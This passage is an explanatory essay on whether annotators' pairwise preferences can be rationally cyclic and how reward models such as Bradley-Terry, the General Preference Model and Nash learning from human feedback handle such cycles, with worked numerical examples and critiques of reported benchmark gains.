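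This is good evidence against an exact Bradley-Terry fit, but the misfit is tiny. Scalar scores lose 0.0034 bits per comparison, or roughly 0.0013 after correcting for noise. No single triple stood out as a cycle. The votes also pool many people and prompts, so little can be inferred from them about any one voter's preferences. Some researchers nonetheless want to keep the cyclic component, and Huang and colleagues build a model that learns it alongside scalar scores.

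### What a scalar reward recovers

A developer who fits Bradley-Terry anyway still gets a set of rewards. Pukdee and colleagues show that the win rates implied by these rewards are as close as possible to the true rates in KL divergence. Xing shows that when win rates are near 50%, the rewards are approximately the scalar component from the least-squares split. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) defines a model's score as its least-squares value, so the score has a meaning whether or not Bradley-Terry is true.

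*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) describes the fitted rewards as pulled towards the best transitive approximation. Despite this description, the fit can get the order wrong even when the preferences are already transitive. In an example of Xing's, A is better than B and B is better than C. Annotators favour the better response in every pair but notice some differences more easily than others. At one setting, A beats B and C 60% of the time each, and B beats C 88% of the time, so the Bradley-Terry fit ranks B first.

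This happens because Bradley-Terry ranks responses by their total wins, as it did in the running cycle. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), following a 2024 proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues, equates this with the Borda count, a voting rule that totals each option's win rates. B's win rates total 1.28 and A's total 1.20. Most annotators prefer A to B, but B ranks higher because it beats a weak response by a wide margin.

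Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) defend the use of fitted rewards in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. Developers usually collect only one label per pair, so a convincing win counts the same as a narrow one. The fitted rewards then rank responses by how many others they beat, and if one response beats all the rest, it comes first. When developers collect several labels per pair, Xiao and colleagues suggest replacing those labels with the majority's choice.

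The suggestion works for Xing's example, where it puts A first, but it leaves the running cycle in a three-way tie. The defence of single labels is weaker, because the response that wins every comparison in the data may not be the one most people prefer. With one label per pair in Xing's example, A wins both its comparisons 36% of the time, and B wins both its comparisons 35% of the time.

The result also depends on which responses the reward model can tell apart. Reward models turn a prompt and response into a list of features, called an embedding, and compute the reward from it. Dong and colleagues divide the avoidable loss into embedding loss, which comes from giving different responses the same features, and agreement cost, which comes from preferences that no scalar reward fits even when the features are different. A richer embedding reduces embedding loss but can expose more cycles,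 which raises agreement cost. In experiments on synthetic data and three real preference datasets, the total was often lowest with an embedding of intermediate size.

In their own small example, three responses form a cycle, each beating the next two thirds of the time. One embedding gives two of the responses the same features, and the other separates all three. Under either embedding, the best reward model gives all three responses the same reward, so the total loss is identical. The richer embedding only changes which heading the loss is counted under. A model with a richer embedding can always ignore the extra detail, so its best achievable loss cannot be higher. If the loss rises in practice, the cause must be something else, such as too little data or imperfect training.

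### Is it a fault?

The main argument that preferences should be representable by a utility function is practical. Training needs something to maximise, and a complete, transitive ranking of a finite set always has a top option. Liu and colleagues assume that every individual has such a ranking, because they think nobody could align a model with even one person whose preferences were cyclic. Another argument is that if annotators are reporting which response is better, and being better is transitive, then the three verdicts in a cycle cannot all be correct.

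Neither argument supports the loop condition. The three pairs at 60% have a clear best response and no contradictory verdicts, and the annotators have no reason to want their odds to multiply. If Bradley-Terry doesn't fit these pairs, the problem is the choice of model. The practical argument also doesn't show that cyclic preferences make alignment impossible. A developer can still avoid every response that the person ranks below all three members of the cycle, but can't find one among the three that the person likes at least as much as the other two.

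A bolder argument is that preferences without a utility function are exploitable, which would make the representation standard and the exploitation standard the same. Writers on AI safety often cite "coherence theorems" as support for this. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, replies that no theorem shows that any agent who cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy would leave the agent better off in some respect the agent cares about, and worse off in none.

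Thornley reviews the arguments usually offered to link an agent's preferences to dominated strategies. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem connects four axioms to the existence of a utility function, but it doesn't mention dominated strategies, and neither do the related theorems of Savage and of Bolker and Jeffrey. Dutch book arguments involve guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences, so it cannot show what happens to an agent without them. Money-pump arguments connect preferences to losses, but they aren't theorems because they need substantive assumptions about how the agent chooses.

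Several readers objected in the comments. One called the title plainly wrong, arguing that these theorems are about coherence in an ordinary sense because they prove that agents who follow certain principles have certain properties. Thornley replies that people may use the name that way, but that such theorems don't support the claim about exploitation. The same reader doubted that anyone believes every advanced AI must maximise expected utility, because an AI could be inconsistent about something trivial. Thornley says he is disputing a weaker claim, that every agent who fails to maximise expected utility would pursue a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation.

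Others argued that decision theory concerns only behaviour, so an agent whose choices look like utility maximisation counts as a maximiser whatever happens inside it. Thornley replies, much as Bales does with the fruit trades, that whether a strategy is dominated depends on what the agent cares about as well as on its behaviour.

Thornley is right about the theorems, whatever they are called. A proof that no utility function fits a model judge's verdicts doesn't show whether anyone can profit from those verdicts. But an agent with cyclic preferences may still be exploitable, because the upfront money pump requires only a strict preference at each step and a few premises about choice.

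Thornley's own defence against money pumps is a policy of never choosing an option that the agent likes less than one it has already turned down. This policy would let the candidate in the dean's office keep A for free, but only by having her refuse C while preferring it to A, as resolute choice does. Thornley proves that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, but the proof assumes that strict preferences are transitive, so it doesn't apply to her.

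### Ties that may hide a preferential gap

Thornley designed the policy for agents who violate completeness. Suppose someone has a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and their wedding album, so they prefer neither, even if a dollar is added to the egg. If they have the egg, an exploiter could offer to swap it for the album, then offer to swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. They might accept both trades and end up a dollar poorer, but their preferences don't require them to. Under the policy they refuse the second trade. They don't prefer the egg minus a dollar to the album, so refusing doesn't leave them with something they like less.

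A scalar reward model cannot have a preferential gap, since any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. A pairwise preference model cannot represent one either, because it always outputs a probability. When an annotation form has no tie option, people who cannot compare two responses have to pick one, which produces something like a 50% split in the data.

The loop test treats an even split between two responses as indifference. Suppose a prompt asks for a wedding toast, and response A is funny, B is moving, and A⁺ is A with a clumsy sentence fixed. Annotators prefer A⁺ to A 90% of the time, but split evenly between A and B and between A⁺ and B. The log-odds around the loop are 2.197, 0 and 0, which don't sum to zero. These rates violate even weak stochastic transitivity, because A wins at least half the time against B, and B does against A⁺, but A wins only 10% of the time against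 A⁺. If the even splits reflect preferential gaps, however, no annotator has intransitive preferences. They prefer A⁺ to A and have no view on how either compares with B.

Fitting Bradley-Terry to equal numbers of these comparisons ranks B midway between the two versions of A. The model predicts that A⁺ beats B 64% of the time and that B beats A 64% of the time. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives all three toasts equal probability, the optimal policy produces A⁺ 99.7% of the time and almost never produces the moving toast, although annotators chose it as often as the funny one.

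An even split can have other causes. Half the annotators may firmly prefer one response and half the other, or, as Xing emphasises, one response may be much better in a way that annotators don't notice. He proves that choice rates alone cannot separate how much better a response is from how much attention annotators paid. Unnoticed differences are the worrying possibility for safety, because a response with a subtle flaw could appear tied with a better one.

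Improving one response slightly, as with A⁺, helps to detect a gap if annotators notice the improvement. Ajayi and colleagues' ladders of improved statements test for gaps this way, although their models nearly always gave a firm verdict. Response times may also help. Xing analysed 31,854 choices in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Responses took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The response time carried some information about the size of the difference, whereas a single choice carried almost none. It is unknown whether this also holds for judging prose.

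How analysts count ties can change whether preferences appear transitive. Chatbot Arena voters declared a tie in 31% of comparisons, and Xing's main analysis leaves those votes out. When he counted each tie as half a win for each model, the evidence for a cyclic component weakened from p = 0.008 to p = 0.06. Neither method distinguishes voters who found the answers equally good from voters who could not compare them.

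## Theories on which intransitive preferences can be rational

Both the money-pump argument and the case for a utility function are most convincing when an option's value doesn't depend on the alternative. Several economists and philosophers deny that value is always independent in this way. If the reasons for choosing A depend on whether the alternative is B or C, a person could have a good reason for each preference in a cycle, and an annotator with such cyclic preferences would be reporting those reasons correctly.

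### Regret theory

David Bell published regret theory in 1982, as did Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden. The theory assumes that how people feel about what they get depends partly on what they would have got by choosing differently. Sugden (1991), in *Rational Choice*, gives the example of betting on a horse that loses. The bettor loses the stake and may also regret the bet.

Bikhchandani and Segal (2021), in *Intransitivity in the Small and in the Large*, state the theory as a rule. A person prefers X to Y if

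Σ Pr(s) · ψ(x_s, y_s) > 0

The sum runs over the possible states of the world s, and x_s and y_s are what X and Y pay in state s. The function ψ measures the elation of getting x when the other choice would have paid y. It is negative if y is larger, and swapping x and y reverses its sign. Many versions add regret aversion, which makes one large gap count for more than two smaller gaps with the same total.

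Suppose three states are equally likely, and three options pay as follows:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Let ψ be the square of the difference, with a minus sign when the person gets less. Choosing A over B brings regret of 1 in each of the first two states and elation of 4 in the third. The total is −1 − 1 + 4 = 2, so the person prefers A to B. Comparing B with C, or C with A, gives the same three numbers in a different order, so the person also prefers B to C and C to A.

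The shape of ψ determines whether there is a cycle and which way it runs. If ψ were the plain difference, the total would be −1 − 1 + 2 = 0, and the person would be indifferent. If regret grew as the square root of the difference, the total would be −0.59 and the cycle would run the other way. The decision theorist Peter Fishburn gives a similar example with four options, each of which pays $7,000, $8,000, $9,000 or $10,000 depending on the state. Each option pays $1,000 more than the next in three states and $3,000 less in the fourth. Someone who compares options by counting the states in which each pays more would have a cycle, and someone whose regret grows as the square of the difference would have a cycle in the opposite direction.

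One objection is that A, B and C are the same lottery, because each pays 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, so it seems odd to prefer one to another. Regret theorists reply that these probabilities don't show which payoffs occur together. Someone who chose A over B and receives 1 knows that B would have paid 2. If A and B paid out on separate draws, regret theory would also predict indifference, because getting 1 and missing 2 would be as likely as getting 2 and missing 1.

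Sugden defends letting regret count by appealing to David Hume's view that reason only serves the passions. On this view, regret is one more passion, neither reasonable nor unreasonable, and a theory of rational choice has to take it as given. This argument defends only people who really would feel the regret, not those who wouldn't and merely give large gaps too much weight when choosing.

In *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, Loomes and Sugden extend the theory to choices among more than two options. They show that a person with cyclic preferences need not trade forever or lose everything to a money pump. Their result does not rule out the person paying for something they could have kept for free.

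Regret theory has no transitive version of its own. Bikhchandani and Segal (2011), in *Transitive regret*, prove that preferences based on regret are intransitive unless they agree with expected utility. The table above shows why. Its three comparisons all have the same total, so they are either three ties or a cycle. Transitivity therefore requires ties, whatever the three payoffs are, and that means

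ψ(x, z) = ψ(x, y) + ψ(y, z)

The log-odds must meet this same condition for Bradley-Terry to fit. It makes ψ(x, y) equal to u(x) − u(y) for some utility function u, so regret no longer has a distinctive role.

In an experiment by Loomes, Chris Starmer and Sugden, which Bikhchandani and Segal describe, option A paid 18 in the first of three states, B paid 8 in the first two, and C paid 4 in all three. The states had probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40%. A significant number of people chose A over C, C over B, and B over A. If people's regret grew as the square of the difference in money, they would rank the options A, B, C, without a cycle. The cycle follows if regret grows as the square of the difference in the value of the money, and that value grows more slowly than the amount, for instance as its 0.7th power.

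Bikhchandani and Segal doubt that people would behave this way with large sums. The usual explanation of the experiment is that people barely notice the gaps between 8 and 4 and between 4 and 0, but do notice the gap between 8 and 0. If the payoffs were 1,000 times larger, nobody would ignore any of these gaps. They suggest that such cycles may come from too little reflection and would disappear when more is at stake. They prove that the original theory cannot accommodate this, because if it allows one cycle, it allows cycles everywhere, among large payoffs as well as small ones. They therefore propose a more flexible version. If they are right about reflection, annotators who judge hundreds of pairs quickly, with little at stake in each, are especially likely to produce cycles they wouldn't defend.

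### Qualities in place of states

An annotator doesn't win either response, so she has no payoff to regret. But the arithmetic still applies if the table's three columns are qualities, such as accuracy, clarity and brevity, instead of states. Suppose she scores each response from 1 to 3 on each quality and gives wide gaps disproportionate weight. She then prefers A to B because A's two-point lead in brevity outweighs its one-point deficits in accuracy and clarity. For similar reasons, she prefers B to C and C to A.

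Fishburn describes a family of such models, which apply a function to the difference between the options on each attribute and add up the results. He also cites a 1954 study in which Kenneth May asked 62 college students to compare three hypothetical marriage partners. The first was very intelligent, plain and well off. The second was intelligent, very good-looking and poor. The third was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. A student who chose whoever was ahead on more attributes would prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, which is Condorcet's paradox with attributes in place of voters.

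Fishburn believes that reasonable people sometimes have cyclic preferences that reflect their true feelings, and he considers decision theorists' aversion to them unjustified. He may be right about feelings, but an annotator's job is usually to judge which response would serve a user better, and the user will see only one. For a user reading only A, the wide gap in brevity between A and B no longer exists. If a low score matters because it makes a response nearly useless, that is a fact about the response itself, so a scalar reward can include it by subtracting a lot for any score of 1. In this example, that would leave all three responses equal, since each has one such score.

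### A utility function of two options

Fishburn replaces the ordinary utility function with a function φ of two options, and a person prefers p to q exactly when φ(p, q) is above zero. The function is skew-symmetric, which means that φ(p, q) = −φ(q, p), so p beats q by as much as q loses to p. It is also bilinear, which means that its value for two lotteries is an average over the options they might produce:

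φ(p, q) = Σ p(a) · q(b) · φ(a, b)

Here p(a) is the probability that lottery p produces option a, q(b) is the probability that q produces b, and the sum covers every pair. The full name is skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility. The fund manager who wanted whichever portfolio was more likely to win has a simple version of it, in which φ(a, b) is 1 if a earns more than b, −1 if a earns less, and 0 if they earn the same.

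Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, show that preferences have this form if and only if they satisfy three axioms:

- Continuity: a small enough change to a lottery doesn't overturn a strict preference.
- Convexity: if p is better than both q and r, it is better than any mix of them, and the same holds if it is worse than both.
- Symmetry: a more technical condition on indifference, which lets φ(p, q) and φ(q, p) have the same size. Fishburn was unsure whether to regard it as a convention or as something one could test.

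The axioms of SSB utility do not include transitivity or independence. Adding both makes φ(p, q) equal to u(p) − u(q), which is expected utility. When two lotteries pay out on separate draws, SSB utility and regret theory are the same.

When the top options form a cycle, each option on its own loses to another, but Fishburn showed that some lottery is at least as good as every other lottery. This can be shown with a game in which one player chooses a lottery p, the other chooses a lottery q, and the second pays the first φ(p, q). Skew-symmetry makes the game fair, because swapping the players only reverses the payment. The minimax theorem, a basic result of game theory, then guarantees that some lottery never loses on average, whatever the opponent chooses.

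Brandl and Brandt give an example in which 100 delegates vote on four proposals for a national budget. A beats B by 40 votes, B beats C by 10, and C beats A by 10. D loses to both A and C by 80 votes, but beats B by 10. If φ is the winning margin, the best mix is one sixth A, one sixth B and two thirds C. Against B, the share of A gains 40/6 and the share of C loses 20/3, so the mix ties with B. It also ties with A and C, and beats D by 65. Since money can be divided, the delegates can adopt the mix as an actual budget, with 25% for education, 26.7% for transport, 30% for health and 18.3% for the military.

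Brandl and Brandt answer the money-pump argument by saying that a person who can choose any mix of options would take the best mix and refuse to trade it. A language model cannot write one sixth of a response, so its mix has to be a random draw between responses. The person would refuse to trade before the draw, but if the draw produces A, they would still rather have C.

Brandl and Brandt also use two standard conditions to show that choices can be consistent without transitivity. Contraction requires that an option chosen from a set is still chosen from any smaller set that contains it. Expansion requires that an option chosen from each of two sets is also chosen when they are combined. Someone with cyclic preferences over three options and no way of mixing them cannot satisfy contraction. If she picks A from all three, she must pick A when only A and C are left, but she prefers C. If she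 can mix options, she can pick a mix of all three, which isn't in the smaller set, so contraction doesn't apply to it. Brandl and Brandt prove that choices from sets of lotteries satisfy both conditions exactly when they follow some continuous and convex preference relation, which need not be transitive.

A pairwise preference model has Fishburn's form if its answers are consistent in both orders, because P(A beats B) − ½ then changes sign when A and B swap places. His result therefore weakens the practical argument that training needs a utility function to maximise. Training can still have a target when preferences are cyclic, provided that a random mix of responses is acceptable. This shows only that cyclic preferences are workable, not that there is a reason to have them.

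### Value that depends on the comparison

The philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels offer such a reason. They argue that "better than" is itself not transitive, so someone who judged every pair correctly could end up with a cycle. Their best-known argument starts with a year of agony. A pain that is 1% milder but lasts twice as long seems worse, and each further step of the same kind seems worse again. After about 460 steps, the pain is a hundredth as intense, perhaps a mild headache. If "worse than" were transitive, the headache would be worse than the year of agony, and many people find that impossible to believe, however long the headache lasts.

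Temkin explains intransitive preferences by arguing that different factors matter in different comparisons. Duration can outweigh a small difference in intensity between two pains, but not the difference between agony and a headache.

John Broome, a philosopher and economist, replies that "better than" is transitive because of what it means, just as "taller than" is. Temkin would say that this assumes each thing has a degree of goodness as it has a height, which is the point in dispute. Another reply rejects one of the judgements. If the badness of a pain is its intensity times its duration, every step nearly doubles it, and the headache is worse than the agony. If no amount of headache can outweigh agony, then at some step in the series the longer duration must fail to make up for the lower intensity. Both views keep "worse than" transitive. The series also depends on judgements that nobody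 is in a position to make, because the headache would have to last for a number of years with 138 digits.

Annotation guidelines can have the structure that Temkin describes. Suppose they tell annotators to prefer fewer errors even if each is slightly more serious, but never to accept a dangerous error in order to avoid typos. With enough responses between one dangerous error and many typos, an annotator who follows both rules perfectly will produce a cycle, and the guidelines will need attention rather than her labels.

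Warren Quinn's self-torturer, from 1990, has a related problem. He wears a device that delivers an electric current at settings from 0 to 1,000. Once a week he can move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never go back down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he prefers to move up every time. At the top he is in so much pain that he would give back all the money to return to 0. Quinn thought the self-torturer should choose a sensible stopping point in advance and keep to it, which is close to the resolute choice that Gustafsson rejects.

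Another reply is that neighbouring settings are not equally painful. Gustafsson points out in *Money-Pump Arguments* that two cups of sweetened coffee can taste the same as each other even though only one of them tastes noticeably different from a third. Likewise, if the self-torturer can tell setting 51 from setting 0 but can't tell 50 from 0, then 50 and 51 differ in a way he can discover. He has a reason to count that difference, even though he can't feel it directly. A defender of Quinn could answer that a difference nobody feels is not a difference in pain.

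That answer is harder for an annotator to give. She might compare 200 drafts of a response, each with one more useful sentence than the last. She may prefer every draft to the one before, because one sentence hardly affects the reading time, and still prefer the first draft to the last. But reading time adds up whether or not she notices it, so at some point she prefers a longer draft that isn't worth the extra time.

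### Describing the options more finely

The economist Paul Anand has argued since the 1990s that rationality does not require transitivity. Brandl and Brandt quote his remark from 2009 that economists and philosophers have "dramatically reevaluated" transitivity's status. In one of his examples, a guest would take a large apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but if her host offers only the two apples, she politely takes the small one. Her reason for the last choice doesn't apply to the other two, because taking the large apple is greedy only when it leaves someone else the small one.

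Broome instead keeps transitivity and says that the options in such cases have been described too coarsely. In his example, a man prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, which frightens him. Offered only mountaineering or home, he would go mountaineering, because staying at home would then be cowardly. His preferences seem to form a cycle because "staying at home" covers two options, one cowardly and one not. Once these are separated, his ranking is transitive, with staying at home without cowardice first, then Rome, then mountaineering, then staying at home as a coward.

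The same device would remove any cycle. If "A when the alternative was B" and "A when the alternative was C" count as different options, and B and C are split in the same way, the three options become six and each of the three preferences concerns a different pair. Transitivity only constrains preferences that share an option, so it doesn't constrain these. Anand concludes that transitivity can't be a requirement on behaviour, since any behaviour can satisfy it under some description.

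Gustafsson's remedy is to treat two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. He thinks the man can rationally care about being a coward, but not about the mere fact that one alternative was on offer instead of another. The options to compare are therefore home without cowardice, Rome and mountaineering. If the man also preferred mountaineering to home without cowardice, his preferences would form a real cycle, which a money pump could exploit because someone could offer him that choice.

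Sugden sees a problem for anyone who preserves transitivity by describing the options more finely and also wants a utility function. Leonard Savage's theorem, which derives expected utility from axioms about choice, requires that any two acts could be offered against each other and that any consequence could be assigned to any state. Finely described consequences such as "staying at home when the alternative was Rome" don't fit, because nobody can choose between that and "staying at home when the alternative was mountaineering". The theorem does apply to coarser descriptions, but these may omit something that matters, such as regret, and a rational person may then violate transitivity. Sugden concludes that Savage's theory cannot justify transitivity as a requirement of rationality. According to Sugden, Broome would interpret a preference that no choice could reveal as a judgement about which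 outcome is better overall.

Gustafsson's restriction also depends on whether rationality can require indifference. On the Humean view that Sugden describes, no passion is unreasonable, so a person may care about anything, including which alternative was on offer, and redescription has no limit. The restriction works only for someone who accepts that some differences are not worth caring about, which is a claim about what matters as well as about consistency.

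Veit (2024), in *What to make of intransitive preferences?*, argues that the debate wrongly assumes that one true theory of rationality will settle whether transitivity is required. He thinks the role of transitivity in a model should depend on the model's purpose. This view is helpful for annotation, where the purpose can determine which differences count. A developer can tell annotators which differences to consider without waiting for philosophers to agree on what rationality requires.

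Suppose three responses answer a question about a medicine. A refuses to give a dose, B gives vague advice, and C gives the usual dose with warnings. An annotator prefers A to B because B wastes the reader's time, and B to C because giving a dose could be risky. She prefers C to A because the refusal looks evasive next to a careful answer. This resembles the case of the man and the mountains, except that his alternatives really change. Staying at home isn't cowardly if nobody offers him mountaineering. But the language model could have written C whichever two responses the annotator saw, so if the refusal is evasive, it is just as evasive beside B, and she didn't notice it there.

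One way to check is to ask her about A and B again after she has seen C. If she now prefers B, she ranks them B, C, A, and the cycle came from something she had overlooked. If she still prefers A to B, her reason may depend on the pair. Whether a reward model should reproduce that reason depends on what the developer asked her. The reason doesn't belong in an answer to "Which response is better for the user?", because the user never sees the pair. But if the question was "Which of these two would you choose?", her cyclic answers are correct.

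## Preference models that keep cycles

On the reporting standard, a preference model is good if it reports the preferences its developers built it to report. If those preferences form a cycle, an accurate report contains the cycle. In the running example (A over B 80%, B over C 70%, C over A 60%), a model that keeps the cycle predicts single verdicts correctly 70% of the time on average. The best ranking (A, B, C) averages 63.3% because it puts A above C, which is wrong 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry fit, which ties B with C and puts A above both, averages 56.7%.

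### Whose preferences, and when

The standard can't be applied until someone decides whose preferences the model should represent. Munos and colleagues choose those of the whole pool, so an accurate model can contain a cycle even if every member's preferences are transitive. For a developer who wants to know what cardiologists prefer, even a model that perfectly represents the general public's preferences would fail the standard.

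Developers also have to choose between people's immediate preferences and the ones they would keep after some thought. Suppose an annotator's verdicts on three separate pairs form a cycle, but she ranks B first when she sees all three responses together, as many of Butler and Pogrebna's students did with lotteries. A model built to predict her next click should keep the cycle, while one built to predict her considered view should rank B first, even though this conflicts with her labels. Ordinary comparison data contain only the labels, so high accuracy on new labels is evidence that a model predicts immediate preferences but doesn't show whether it predicts considered ones.

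### The General Preference Model

A model that reads two responses together can contain any cycle, but it is expensive to use. Comparing 100 responses with each other takes 4,950 readings, and the answer may change when the two responses swap places. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems with what they call the General Preference Model. It reads each response once, with its prompt, and turns it into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In the simplest version the vector has two numbers, a and b, and the score of response i against response j is

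s(i, j) = a_i · b_j − b_i · a_j

The score is the log-odds that response i beats response j. It is skew-symmetric, meaning that swapping the two responses only flips its sign, so their order can't affect which one is preferred. The model's mathematical precursor, Fishburn's utility function of two options, is also skew-symmetric. If b is 1 for every response, the score is a_i − a_j and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry with a as the reward.

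Letting b vary makes room for cycles. These vectors reproduce the running cycle:

| Response | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1.386 |
| C | −0.611 | −0.405 |

For A against B, the score is 1 × 1.386 − 0 × 0 = 1.386, the log-odds of an 80% win rate. The same calculation gives 0.847 for B against C and 0.405 for C against A, which correspond to win rates of 70% and 60%.

Vectors of two numbers can be drawn as arrows from a common centre. One response beats another if the second arrow lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from the first, so three responses whose arrows are spread around the circle can each beat the next. With more numbers per vector, the model adds up the scores from several such circles. Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors with 2k numbers can reproduce any table of log-odds among k responses.

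In their implementation, every vector has length 1, and factors computed from the prompt rescale the scores. Vectors of two numbers then can't represent the running cycle, because its three log-odds would have to be the side lengths of a triangle, and 1.386 is more than 0.847 + 0.405 = 1.252. Vectors of four numbers are enough to represent it.

### Where the test cycles came from

Zhang and colleagues tested the model on four sets of cyclic preferences, with 216 to 363 instances each. It predicted 100% of the verdicts in every set, while Bradley-Terry models scored between 50.0% and 62.9%. Their abstract compares Bradley-Terry to random guessing on such data, which is a little unfair. A strict ranking can get at most two of the three comparisons in a three-way cycle right, so a scalar model can score at most 66.7%, and three of the four Bradley-Terry models came within about five points of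 that.

The cycles come from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which several responses to each prompt are rated on instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues looked for sets of three responses that form a cycle if the criterion changes from pair to pair. For example, A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on honesty. They then recorded the three results as preferences, without the criteria.

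This is a fair test of whether a model can store a cycle, but it isn't evidence that people have such cycles. UltraFeedback's ratings came from AI rather than people, and the cycle appears only because the data don't record which criterion each comparison used. On honesty alone, the three responses in the example rank C, A, B. A scalar model given the criterion for each comparison could reproduce every verdict.

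An appendix gives two examples meant to show cycles without a change of criterion. In the first, three responses describe an arts centre in Mississippi. Their ratings on the four criteria add up to 14 for A, 13 for B and 17 for C, which ranks them C, A, B. In the second, about a school cooking competition, the totals are 16, 18 and 18. Counting the criteria on which each response is ahead doesn't produce a cycle in either example. Zhang and colleagues get their cycles by supposing that "some evaluators" would prefer A to B and others B to C, each for a different reason, which is possible but doesn't follow from the ratings.

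### Gains on ordinary benchmarks

The model also did better than Bradley-Terry on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model picks the correct or better response. The average score rose from 74.85% to 82.29% with Gemma-2B as the base model, and from 90.56% to 91.90% with Llama-3.1-8B. The model's scores are the best results from four vector lengths.

It is hard to see how cycles could explain the General Preference Model's gain over Bradley-Terry on RewardBench, since each question has a right answer and a scalar model could in principle get them all. The size of the gain is also uncertain. When Huang and colleagues retrained the models with Gemma-2B, Bradley-Terry scored 79.76% and the General Preference Model scored at most 80.99%. The gap shrank from 7.4 points to 1.2, mostly because the Bradley-Terry baseline improved.

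Zhang and colleagues then trained policies with both kinds of model and measured the policies' win rates against AlpacaEval's fixed baseline. They ran two training methods for three rounds each, with preference models of two sizes. The General Preference Model gave the higher win rate in all 12 comparisons. But judges tend to favour long responses, and on AlpacaEval's length-corrected win rate the General Preference Model did worse in 10 of the 12.

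In the most extreme case, the average response grew to 3,249 tokens, compared with 1,969 under Bradley-Terry. The win rate rose from 38.56% to 41.54%, but the length-controlled rate fell from 40.37% to 38.98%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their model may recognise the value of comprehensive answers. When they also normalised for length during training, the two length-controlled rates were almost identical, at 45.55% and 45.51%. The simpler explanation is that longer responses accounted for much of the higher win rate.

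### A separate place for the ranking

Huang and colleagues object that the General Preference Model mixes up ranking and cycling. Suppose a fourth response, D, beats all three members of a cycle. The model can't represent this with two numbers per vector, because the cycle's vectors must spread all the way around the circle, and D can only beat vectors in the half-circle on one side of its own. This would be a serious defect in practice, since D is the response a developer would want to find.

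Vectors of four numbers solve the problem, because one circle can hold the cycle and the other can put D above it. Huang and colleagues claim that for vectors of any length, some cycle leaves no room for a response like D. Their proof shows only that no D fits beside vectors that repeat the same circle in every part. Their four-number construction produces the same cycle, up to a change of scale, and does leave room for D. The claim may still be true of other cycles.

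Their alternative, the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, gives each response a scalar reward as well as a vector, and adds the two scores:

s(i, j) = r_i − r_j + (vector score of i against j)

Huang and colleagues' model builds in the split between scalar and cyclic components. They acknowledge that it is mathematically a General Preference Model with part of the vector reserved for the ranking. In synthetic tests with a cycle and a dominant response, it learned the dominant response faster than the earlier model and ended up more accurate. They built those cycles from UltraFeedback too, again by changing the criterion.

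Their main test is RewardBench 2, where a model has to pick out the best of four responses. The table shows average accuracy, using the better of two vector lengths where there was a choice:

| Model | Gemma-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| General Preference Model | 56.40% | 70.08% |
| Hybrid Reward-Cyclic | 57.63% | 70.95% |

Huang and colleagues highlight the Ties domain, where several answers are equally valid. With Llama, the hybrid scored 74.51% there, and both rivals scored 73.53%. All the scores in that domain are consistent with a total of 102 questions, which would make the hybrid's lead one question.

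The ablations, which remove one part of the model at a time, don't establish where the gain comes from. Huang and colleagues removed the factor that depends on the prompt, the limit on the size of the reward, or the fixed vector length, with two base models and two vector lengths. Accuracy fell in nine of the 12 cases, by up to 1.14 points, and rose in the other three, by up to 0.58. These changes are similar in size to the hybrid's 0.85-point lead over Bradley-Terry with Llama.

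### Capacity or cycles?

A sceptic can argue that these models do better because they are more flexible, not because they can represent cycles. Some of Huang and colleagues' results suggest this. Their vector score is purely cyclic only if the vectors average to zero. In the trained Gemma model, the average was about (0.13, −0.51), more than half the length of a single vector. The vectors cluster on one side of the circle, where they can represent a ranking, and Huang and colleagues accept that the vector score may be capturing some of the ranking.

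Their training schedule gives the scalar score a weight of 1 + 1/√t in round t and the vector score a weight of 1 − 1/√t. The vector score therefore has a weight of 0 in the first round, 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third. With the Llama preference model, this schedule reached a length-controlled win rate of 41.90%. Giving both scores full weight throughout reached 40.62%, barely more than the 40.56% from Bradley-Terry. The reverse schedule, which starts with the vector score alone, reached 38.66%. With the Gemma preference model, though, full weight throughout reached 43.00%, compared with 40.08% for Bradley-Terry, so the vector score seems to contribute something there.

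Defenders reasonably reply that added capacity is unlikely to explain the gains, since the vectors add only a handful of outputs to a model with billions of parameters, and no amount of capacity would let a scalar model exceed 66.7% on a pure three-way cycle. But a product of vectors might also be easier to train than a single reward, which would help even on data without cycles. Replacing the cyclic part with an equally large addition to the scalar part would test this directly, but none of the ablations does so. Testing both models on people's repeated comparisons of the same three responses would be better still.

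### Nash learning from human feedback

When the best responses form a cycle, a policy has no top response to aim at. Munos and colleagues replace the aim of a high reward with the aim of not losing. They imagine a game in which two players each choose a policy, each policy writes a response, and the preference model gives the probability that the first response wins. The policy they want is

π* = argmax_π min_π′ P(π beats π′)

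The equilibrium policy, or Nash equilibrium, is the policy that does best against its toughest opponent. As with Fishburn's lotteries, the minimax theorem guarantees that it never loses on average. Munos and colleagues call this approach Nash learning from human feedback.

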